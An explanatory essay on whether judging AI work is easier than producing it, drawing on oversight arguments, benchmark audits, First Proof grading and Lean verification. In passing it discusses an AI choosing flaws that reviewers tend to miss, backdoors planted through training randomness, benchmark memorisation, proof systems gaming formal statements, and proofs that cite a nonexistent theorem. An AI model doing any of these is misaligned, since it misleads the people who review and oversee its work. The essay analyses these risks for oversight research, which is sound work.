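| Judge a proposed answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Judge an answer together with an objection to it | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |

H is a reviewer who says yes or no, q is the question, x is an answer and y is an objection. The symbol ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y". Training on human preferences belongs in the middle row. For example, a person who cannot make a robot do a backflip can still recognise one, so the AI system only has to find movements that the person approves.

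Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, because people cannot judge every answer on their own. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for the reviewer to notice, so it should survive every possible objection, and somebody has to think of the objections. They give the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go. Only a player of about the same strength can judge whether a move it suggests is good. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) showed that, in theory, the judge would need to examine only a very small part of such a debate.

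Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), gave a broader defence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to do alignment research and people to evaluate it. His evidence that evaluating work is easier than doing it came mostly from everyday life. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, spectators can tell who is winning a game, and companies assess employees in much less time than the employees spend working.

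Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, and four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. When two committees assessed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most papers get rejected. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance, and 77% agreement would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.39. Both committees could also accept a paper that is wrong. Leike acknowledges that academic research is notoriously hard to evaluate, and he claims only that checking is easier than doing for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS.

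He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, even a human researcher who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every company would have to solve it again for itself.

Leike lists several exceptions. One is that signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. When he used this example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures are hard to forge but anyone can check them. He also expects work to be harder to evaluate when its maker is trying to fool the reviewer, and he is unsure how much easier it is to check code than to write it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it.

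### Wentworth's objections

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the argument from NP is nearly circular. By definition, NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that solutions are usually easy to check.

His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone who has taken a programming lesson can write one that prints "hello" and stops. But no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will halt, so checking someone else's program for this property can be much harder than writing one that has it.

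A commenter replied that a customer who receives a baffling program can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Leike would similarly throw away an AI system's code if it relied on a hunch the system could not support, even though the hunch might be right. This policy prevents many false positives but produces more false negatives. It works well if the system can produce a clear alternative, but badly if nobody can follow the only good answer. It also requires reviewers to notice when work is beyond their competence, and a wrong answer that looks simple will not prompt them to send it back.

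In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth makes another objection that does not depend on computer science. He argues that if he researched almost anything in his house, from the carpet to the fridge, he would find flaws he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them in the shop because he didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix what customers don't notice. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to miss flaws in the same way.

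One commenter had the opposite experience, usually finding that the designers of a popular product had thought of more than the commenter had. A fridge can also have a dozen hidden flaws and still be much better than one the buyer could build. So buyers may miss a great deal, as Wentworth argues, and still find it easier to judge a fridge than to make one, as Leike argues. Neither has measured how often hidden flaws matter. Wentworth says his view could be tested, but that this would be costly because it would mean investigating many products in depth.

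### Five things to check

How much easier checking is than doing depends on the task, and sudoku is close to the best case. A child who could not have solved the puzzle can confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. A grid that passes this check cannot have a hidden fault. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* uses sudoku as a standard example of a task that is slow to do and trivial to check.

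Factorisation, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number, is just as easy to check if the answer includes the factors. Someone factorising 8,633 by trying each prime in turn would fail 23 times before reaching 89, but checking that the factors are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. The gap is far wider for larger numbers. According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a computer can check two 1,000-digit prime factors in a split second, but finding them from their product is practically impossible.

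Checking can also be harder than doing. Suppose an AI system is asked for a number that is the product of exactly two primes. It can multiply 89 by 97, but a reviewer who receives only the result, 8,633, has to find the factors to be sure it is correct. Checking is easy if the reviewer also gets the factors, so it helps to ask an AI system to include evidence with its answer.

A chess move is harder to judge because its value depends on what happens next. If each player has about 30 legal moves, there are about 810,000 ways to play the next four turns. A strong player can ignore nearly all of them, but a weak player doesn't know which ones to ignore. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm a checkmate, though. Huyen notes that judging the result of a whole game is easier than judging the strength of one move. A beginner can therefore learn which of two chess programs is better by watching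 them play many games, but will still struggle to say whether a particular sacrifice was wise.

Wentworth argues that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given program is secure. The writer can avoid risky features, but the reviewer has to deal with whatever the program contains. Restricting what people can submit can make checking easier. As one commenter on Wentworth's article explains, many websites do not let users post HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless. They accept a simpler format instead.

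Mathematical proof offers a stronger kind of check. Programmers can describe exactly what a program should do and have a computer verify a proof that it does. Wentworth objects that writing the description can take as much work as writing the program, and that the description may leave out something important. Mathematicians face the same difficulty with Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, presents 68 unsolved problems written in Lean. Epoch had an AI system write 18 of the problem statements and warns that some may contain errors, in which case the computer would still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

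A ten-year plan is the hardest of the five to check. Suppose a town council asks an AI system how to revive its high street by 2036. Councillors can check the budget and whether the proposed tram route crosses a river. They can't check whether shoppers will come back, because that hasn't happened yet. Even in 2036, they may not know whether the plan worked or the town got lucky. Wentworth describes a similar case, in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, a worker may not know whether their part caused it.

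### Finding one error and ruling out all errors

In a security review, one successful break-in proves that there is a hole, but no single test proves that there are none. Likewise, one invented quotation shows that a long report contains an error, but finding a hundred genuine quotations does not show that the next one is genuine.

This distinction explains much of the disagreement between Wentworth and his critics. One commenter accepts that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but says it is usually easy to confirm a problem that somebody has correctly identified. People could then use AI systems to find flaws and check each reported flaw themselves. Another commenter asks how this would end, since people who have fixed every reported flaw still have to decide whether to believe that no others remain.

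The value of a clean report depends on how often the reviewer finds a flaw when there is one. Suppose half of a company's 100 programs have a serious security hole, and a reviewer finds 70% of the holes without raising false alarms. The reviewer reports holes in 35 programs and none in the other 65, but 15 of those 65 have a hole the reviewer missed. A program with a clean report therefore still has a 23% chance of being unsafe.

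If three such reviewers make their mistakes independently, they all miss a given hole only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), and the chance that a program with three clean reports is unsafe falls to about 2.6%. If they all miss the same holes, that chance stays at 23%. Leike gives the example of an attacker who plants a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who does not know that this is possible could read the training code at length and see nothing wrong.

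The 70% figure also has to hold for the work under review. Researchers can estimate it by planting errors, but an AI system trying to hide a flaw would choose the kind that reviewers tend to miss. Wentworth expects checking to be hardest against such an adversary.

Whether an imperfect check is good enough depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Wentworth suggests that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing a mistake carried the death penalty. A commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write them under that rule either, and that delegating work only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work. This seems right for expense claims, where an employee who cheats every month will probably get caught. But it is a poor argument for releasing a program if a single security flaw would expose every customer's medical records.

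### Four reasons why a reviewer cannot tell

Even if checking a task is easier than doing it, checking may still be too hard for the reviewer. Following the proof of a difficult theorem is easier than inventing it, for example, but most people can do neither. The fact that checking is easier therefore does not guarantee that people can judge work they could not do.

Reviewers can fail for other reasons too, and these have different remedies. Suppose someone who wants to buy an old house has an AI system write a report on it from photographs and public records:

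| What the buyer lacks | Example | What would help | Is it a competence limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The report has 80 pages and the buyer has one evening | A free weekend | No, it is a matter of cost |
| Knowledge | The buyer has never heard that old ceiling coatings can contain asbestos | Looking it up, or asking someone who knows | Only if the buyer would not think to look it up |
| Skill | The buyer cannot tell whether a crack in the wall is dangerous | A structural engineer | Yes |
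| Any available truth | The report predicts the price of the house in ten years | Waiting | No, since no reviewer could tell today |

A reviewer who lacks time can appear to lack ability. Huyen points out that someone may have to read a whole book to check a summary of it. A reviewer who approves a bad summary without reading the book has not shown that the task is too hard. Checking expert work can take both time and skill. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more.

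A reviewer who knows what to look up can fill a gap in their knowledge given enough time. The buyer who sees the word "asbestos" in the report can search for it. If the report doesn't mention asbestos, the buyer has no reason to search and could read it ten times without seeing the problem. Wentworth's complaint about household goods is mostly about not knowing what to look for. A checklist from someone experienced would fix much of this without making the buyer more skilled.

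Lack of skill is harder to fix. A structural engineer could show the buyer the same photographs and explain what to look for, and the buyer might still be no better at telling the cracks apart. Hiring the engineer to review the report solves the problem for this house, but no such expert exists for work beyond everyone's competence.

When nobody can yet know the answer to a question, it's easy to blame the reviewer's lack of skill, because experts often have confident opinions about such questions. The missing knowledge can be about the reviewer: Wentworth doubts that he could verify which fridge is best for him by his own long-term values, because he doesn't fully understand those values. The psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbots' boundaries had a related problem, because no fact about a reply could show whose standard was right.

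Reviewers can sometimes find out whether a claim is true by gathering more evidence. Wentworth gives the example of a paper claiming that a protein affects inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics but can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is correct. Another laboratory could check the result by repeating the experiment. Leike discusses a harder case, in which an AI system designs a drug and can't explain why it should be safe. A trial could show whether the drug makes patients ill within a year, but not whether it has side effects that take 20 years to appear.

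Leike hoped that alignment research would be easy enough to evaluate, but *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of it are easier to evaluate than others. A reviewer can rerun an experiment, but may have to wait until future AI systems exist to check a prediction about them.

### Doctors and HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well AI models handle medical conversations, seems to offer direct evidence that models have surpassed their reviewers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to write 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria for scoring the answers, roughly ten per conversation. A model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each answer meets.

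OpenAI also had doctors write answers, some from scratch and some by editing a model's answer. Answers written from scratch scored lowest. Editing raised the scores of answers from September 2024 models, but not of answers from the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The reported finding is therefore accurate, but it concerns rewriting answers and is easy to overinterpret.

The doctors did not have to say whether an answer was right or wrong. Someone can spot a dangerous mistake in an answer and still not write a better one overall. Suppose an answer meets six of ten equally important criteria. A doctor corrects a wrong dose, which meets a seventh, and cuts two paragraphs of background that had met two of the original six. The score falls from 60% to 50%, although the patient is now safer.

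The format probably favoured the models. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors do not usually answer patients in long chat messages. Doctors may leave out advice they would give in person, after asking a question or looking at a rash. The grader, GPT-4.1, was also one of the models that beat the doctors, and models used as graders tend to give higher scores to their own outputs. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, which makes a large bias unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

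The newer answers still had room for improvement. o3 scored only 0.60 on the whole benchmark, so its answers lacked a great deal by the standard of the doctors who wrote the criteria. The doctors who edited the answers either did not see what was missing or did not think it was needed. It is quite possible that they did not think it was needed, since experienced doctors often disagree about what a good answer contains.

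HealthBench gives some support to the claim that judging is easier than doing. Doctors wrote the criteria, and the models' answers scored higher on them than other doctors' answers did. Doctors as a group could therefore describe a good answer better than individual doctors could write one in a chat window. To find out whether doctors can still judge the newer models, researchers would have to show them answers with known mistakes and count how many they approve.

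### When several experts approve a wrong answer

A panel may catch a mistake that one doctor misses. Benchmarks are a good test of this, because experts usually review the questions and reference answers before anyone uses them. In 2026, audits of three well-known benchmarks found many errors.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from real open-source projects. A model changes the code, and hidden tests serve as the reference answer for whether the change is correct. SWE-bench Pro uses longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public. FrontierMath contains original problems in advanced mathematics, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describe the audits of the software benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath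 Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports the corrections to the mathematics problems.

| | How auditors chose what to examine | Who reviewed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that the model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts | At least six engineers per problem, with another team rechecking reported faults | 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged | AI agents with a researcher, and separately five engineers per task | 200 broken tasks according to the agents and researcher, 249 according to the engineers |
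| FrontierMath | An AI-assisted review of the benchmark | People checked the AI system's findings | Epoch corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed 12 |

Three experts independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI started with 1,699 problems in 2024 and kept the 500 that seemed sound. A later audit found that many tests required details missing from the instructions. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a model that solved the problem but used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three separate faults, but the instructions described only one.

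A likely reason the first reviewers missed such problems is that they could see the official solution. Someone who has just read a program containing "get_annotation" may not wonder how anyone else would guess the name. All three reviewers could make this mistake, and a fourth who worked the same way might too.

OpenAI audited the problems where it most expected unfair tests, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share is probably higher, since the other 362 problems may also have faults. A test that accepts wrong solutions would make a problem look easy, and this audit left out the problems that o3 reliably solved.

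OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, audited it and withdrew the recommendation. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark) and the other review judged 200 broken (27.4%), from which OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers saw the automated analysis before they finished, although they had to form their own opinion first.

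The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that passed every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some tests are so lax that incomplete work passes, and a model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement. A high score therefore includes some passes that are weak evidence of the model's ability.

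Epoch AI originally had mathematicians review every FrontierMath problem, then ordered a second review of a random sample, which found that about one problem in 20 needed correction. The 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of these errors may have been minor, and the two figures may count different things. But Epoch AI's notice *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, published the month before the revision, reported that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid. Different definitions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the second reviewers probably missed many errors too.

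Publishing a problem does not guarantee that anybody checks it either. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how a reader noticed that the first public example from FrontierMath made no sense as written, which apparently nobody had reported before. The problem's author confirmed that the statement contained a nonsensical formula.

### How strong models exposed the errors

When a strong model keeps failing a problem, the problem may be hard or the reference answer may be wrong. OpenAI used o3's failures to choose which 138 of the 500 problems to audit, so it could assign at least six engineers to each one instead of spreading the same effort over the whole set.

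GPT-5.2 also raised suspicion by solving 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one, the tests required a setting that the instructions did not call for, and the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced it. The model had evidently learned about the setting in training. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about the benchmark, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory.

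Models can also check benchmark questions for flaws. For SWE-bench Pro, AI agents read the surrounding code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts to see whether a model could reasonably have worked out what the tests required. OpenAI says finding such flaws at this scale would have been costly or impractical a short time earlier. The human engineers were harsher than the agents, choosing lax testing as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so human review still added something.

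### Does correcting the errors rescue the argument?

A defender of expert review can reply that the experts' mistakes were corrected. Other experts found them with help from AI systems, and Epoch released a better version of its benchmark. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar, so even the faulty version showed roughly which models were better.

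This is a fair reply, but the corrections depended on favourable conditions. A programmer can write a correct solution and see an unfair test reject it. A mathematician can redo a calculation and compare the result with the reference answer. In both cases, the auditors could show that something was wrong without relying on the authority of the people who had approved it. They also had a specific alleged error to investigate, which is easier than confirming that a problem has no errors. OpenAI and Epoch were also willing to pay for another review of work that experts had already approved.

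A ten-year plan has few of these advantages. If five experts approve it and a strong AI system disagrees, nobody can test the plan in advance to see who is right. The disagreement may still lead the experts to an arithmetic mistake or a river they overlooked. But if the disagreement is about whether shoppers will return to the high street, a larger panel can only report what more people believe.

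The audits also provide limited evidence about the errors that remain. Auditors who start from a model's failures will not notice a wrong reference answer that the model also gives. This could happen if the model has memorised the answer or makes the same mistake as the expert who wrote it. The benchmark then marks the model's answer as correct, so nobody has a reason to recheck it.

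## Experts judging AI-written mathematics and research

Mathematics is one of the most favourable tests of expert review, because each step in a proof either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. Two mathematicians who disagree about a step can usually settle the matter by writing out the details, whereas psychiatrists can reasonably disagree about how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user. Mathematicians also don't have to wait ten years for the outcome, as they would with a plan for a high street.

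Checking a proof is still slow, because one bad step ruins it and the bad step can look as routine as the good ones. A well-known false proof that 2 = 1 starts with two equal numbers, a and b, neither of them zero:

1. a² = ab
2. a² − b² = ab − b²
3. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
4. a + b = b
5. 2b = b, so 2 = 1

Step 4 divides both sides by a − b, which is zero. Readers look for the mistake because the conclusion is absurd. In research the conclusion is usually plausible, and the bad step may rest on a theorem in another paper that the referee has to find and read. This is partly why refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more.

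### First Proof: February 2026

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems try to prove results that mathematicians have already proved but not published. The systems cannot look up the proofs, and the organisers can compare each answer with a human solution.

*First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the test's first batch of problems, ten lemmas (small theorems that help to prove larger ones). Eleven mathematicians posted them on 5 February and gave everyone about a week to prove them. Participants ran their own systems, and nobody formally graded the answers. When the organisers tried public models, they got confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two of the proofs were correct.

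OpenAI's chief scientist said that six of the ten proofs by an unreleased OpenAI model had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more. The company had thought the proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but lost confidence in it after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

Before posting the model's proofs, OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. Choosing the attempt that looks best favours good proofs, but also bad proofs whose mistakes are hard to see.

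Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six problems, but that experts disagreed about whether one of the proofs was valid. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the organisers, said of the mistakes, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Referees normally treat an author's fluent use of advanced terms as some evidence of competence, since people seldom learn the vocabulary without the mathematics. Fluency is much weaker evidence when a language model wrote the proof.

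### First Proof: June 2026

The second batch was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, collected ten new problems with human proofs of at most eight pages, and had an expert check each proof. None of the ten had been solved in earlier trials on several public models. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check an answer.

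Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions. Two or three of them refereed each solution, which carried an animal name in place of the system's. The editors combined the referees' recommendations into one of four grades:

| Grade | What it means | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors are easy to correct, or the mathematics is right but the writing or citations are poor | 12 |
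| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but repairing the proof takes significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two grades counted as a pass. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, the organisers told them to imagine a competent colleague fixing it. If they would trust the fix without reading it, the revisions were minor.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
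|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

(ProofCouncil gave no answer to problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, and technical faults also disrupted Momus.)

Between them, the systems solved seven problems. For problem 5, about an equation with random noise, ProofCouncil found a proof that differed from the human one and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless. No system got far with problem 4, although running ProofCouncil on it cost $951.

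### How far the referees agreed

The referees disagreed most clearly over ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8. The proof depended on a claim that it presented as known, but one of the papers it cited proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time on ways to prove it, but they debated whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection. The editors chose rejection. All three referees recommended major revisions for ChatGPT's answer to problem 10, though one placed it between major revisions and rejection.

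These referees agreed that the proof did not work as written but disagreed about how much effort a repair would take. None of the editors' summaries describes a solution that one referee would have passed and another rejected. The referees agreed far more than the psychiatrists did, but they met in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions, so their opinions were not fully independent.

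The referees also seem to have judged correctness separately from style, unlike the crowd workers who rated confident answers. The organisers told them that a comprehensible, correct proof must get at least "minor revisions", however badly written. The referees agreed that one of Moonshot's proofs was too long and clumsy to meet publication standards, but it still passed because the argument was correct.

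The grades do not show how often the referees approved a wrong proof. The organisers could measure this by planting subtle errors in some correct proofs and counting how many went unnoticed. They have made the solutions and referee reports public, so other mathematicians can at least look for mistakes the referees missed.

### The mistakes that referees caught

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and skim over the hardest ones, sometimes saying only that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". A reader who checked a few steps at random would mostly see the detailed ones.

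ChatGPT's answer to problem 4 quoted a theorem that does not appear in the paper it cited, an earlier one by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was almost exactly what ChatGPT had to prove, so the rest of the proof was easy. All three referees noticed the false citation.

Another mistake took up much less text. In problem 5, ChatGPT cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which means that exceptions are allowed if their total probability is zero. The answer depended on those exceptions. The referees caught the error but said that a non-expert would find it hard to isolate. Judging the proof is therefore beyond most readers' competence, even though specialists could do it within two days.

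Specialists' time is expensive, though. Thirty people working two eight-hour days spend 480 hours, or about 12 hours per solution. At Mercor's average pay of $111 an hour, that is nearly $1,400 per solution, whereas ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its solutions for about $12 each. The estimate is crude because it includes lunch breaks and omits the editors' work, but judging these proofs clearly cost far more than generating them. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organiser, told Scientific American that grading AI-written solutions is "a painful, thankless task".

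### First Proof: October 2026

For the third batch, thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. First Proof (2026) reports that the problems had human solutions of up to 12 pages and that five systems had 24 hours each. The reviewers again did not know which system had written each solution. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) says that this time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work) separately.

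In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), two or three referees read each submission. Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct.

| System | Main model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
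| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 left blank |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own cost $36. Humanize, the only entrant built on a model anyone can download, cost about $2,000, and all of its submissions contained major errors.

Some correct solutions scored poorly on citations or exposition. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct.

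### Why a wrong proof could score below zero

The organisers introduced negative scores so that a system would do better to give no answer than a wrong one. Suppose a right proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system whose proof has a probability p of being right can expect

score from submitting = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

It should therefore submit only if the proof is more likely right than wrong. If wrong proofs scored 0, submitting could never lower the score, so the best policy would be to submit every proof.

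Refereeing a wrong proof may take as long as refereeing a right one, or longer if the mistake is well hidden, whereas a missing answer takes no time to referee. In June, the referees graded 39 solutions, of which 22 failed and were unusable as written.

The June grades also gave systems no credit for admitting failure. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4 made some real progress and stated clearly that it did not prove the result. ChatGPT's answer relied on the theorem that does not exist. Both received the same grade, although ProofCouncil's answer was much less likely to mislead anyone.

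In October, Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. MerLean got four right but apparently answered all ten, so the referees had to read six wrong answers from MerLean and two from Siege. MerLean ranks higher by number of correct answers, but a mathematician with little time for reviewing might prefer Siege.

The penalty helps only if a system can estimate its own chance of being right. Humanize kept submitting and was wrong every time.

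### Why the batches do not add up

The three batches don't establish a trend because they measured different things. In February, companies chose which of their own attempts to present, and mathematicians discussed the answers informally. In June, the organisers ran the systems and used four grades. In October, the organisers used numerical scores, accepted problems with longer solutions and penalised mistakes. The problems were new each time, and nobody knows whether one set was harder than another.

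First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. OpenAI's model went from five to seven, but with only ten problems in each batch, that difference could easily come from the choice of problems. The claim implies that ProofCouncil solved seven in June, but the June report records six passes and one missing answer. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved that last problem, because the ChatGPT model it was built on had solved it.

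### What a proof checker guarantees

Computers can take over some of the referees' work if somebody writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, review the field and stress that an accepted proof can still prove the wrong thing. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. A person or an AI system translates the theorem into Lean, including the definition of every term that Lean's shared library lacks.
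2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, often with commands called tactics that fill in routine steps automatically.
3. Lean expands all of this into a complete proof in which every inference is explicit.
4. A relatively small program, the kernel, checks each inference against the rules of the logic, the axioms and the theorems already in the library. It accepts the proof only if every inference passes.

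Bugs in the tactics are tolerable because the kernel checks what the tactics produce. Confident wording does not affect that check. A Lean proof cannot replace a step with "by standard arguments", and it cannot cite a theorem that does not exist unless somebody openly adds it as an assumption. Several of the mistakes that First Proof's referees caught would therefore have been impossible in a complete Lean proof.

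If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions. The result still depends on the kernel working correctly and on nobody having added a false axiom, but these are much smaller concerns than a gap in a long written proof.

The larger worry is step 1. This line is a complete Lean proof:

`example : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩`

The proof checker Lean will accept a proof that some natural number n stays the same when you subtract 1 from it. This is false in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's natural numbers stop at zero and its library defines 0 − 1 as 0, so the formal statement is true. Because the proof is valid, a person has to notice that "−" does not have its usual meaning.

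Real cases are harder to spot because the meaning of a research theorem may depend on dozens of definitions. A translator might add a condition that no object satisfies, which makes the theorem true but empty. If one AI system writes both the statement and the proof, training that rewards accepted proofs may also favour statements that are easier to prove than the original. Human experts translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted them, which removes that risk.

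Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) describes a website called Left to Solve, which invites people to point AI agents at 45,232 open problems. Press reports in December credited the site with 2,616 solutions. According to the post, thousands of submissions that passed the machine check still need further judgment, and many turned out to address the wrong question. Number 10 is a personal blog, so these claims need confirmation, but this is the kind of failure to expect when translation is automatic and nobody reads the statements.

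Checking a theorem's translation into Lean is still far less work than checking its proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in November the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the help of Claude. He released it as a Lean proof of reportedly 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. Reading the proof at one line every five seconds would take almost 12 years of full-time work. The hypothesis itself takes a few lines to state in Lean, using definitions that many mathematicians have already examined.

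A long Lean proof does not always settle a question. In the same month, Alpöge posted a proof, with about 600,000 lines of Lean, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Lean can check only the parts of an argument that are formalized in it, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that the numerical part had not been released and that nobody had independently checked the proof.

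Software can also help compare a formal statement with the original. Jiang and colleagues describe FormalAlign, a model trained to score how well the two match. They say it may reduce the cost of review but cannot by itself show that the two mean the same thing. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of review.

### Three ways of checking OpenAI's results

OpenAI has published AI-written mathematics with three quite different kinds of check behind it.

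In May 2026, OpenAI released a result on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. (With four points the answer is five, from two equilateral triangles that share a side.) Nine mathematicians verified the result in a companion paper. This is expert review at its best, because the mathematicians had one argument to study and put their names to their verdict. But it is hard to repeat often, since nine readers for each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would mean 3,348 assignments, each for someone who knows the relevant area of mathematics.

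OpenAI's ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science, from August, came with machine-checked proofs. The reader of such a proof can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, but may learn less about why the theorem is true.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the problems, or about 156, so checking the other 216 or so depends at least partly on human readers. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

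By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues rightly consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics, since referees often ask human authors for them too. The 17 make up less than 5% of the 372 problems, but that figure counts only mistakes found within four days, so it is not an error rate. Most of the manuscripts had probably had few careful readers in that time.

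At the pace of First Proof's June meeting, thirty experts would need about 37 working days to grade 722 manuscripts. This estimate is optimistic, because First Proof limits solutions to a few pages and recruits referees for ten known topics. OpenAI's problems come from most areas of mathematics, and many would need experts outside any given group of thirty.

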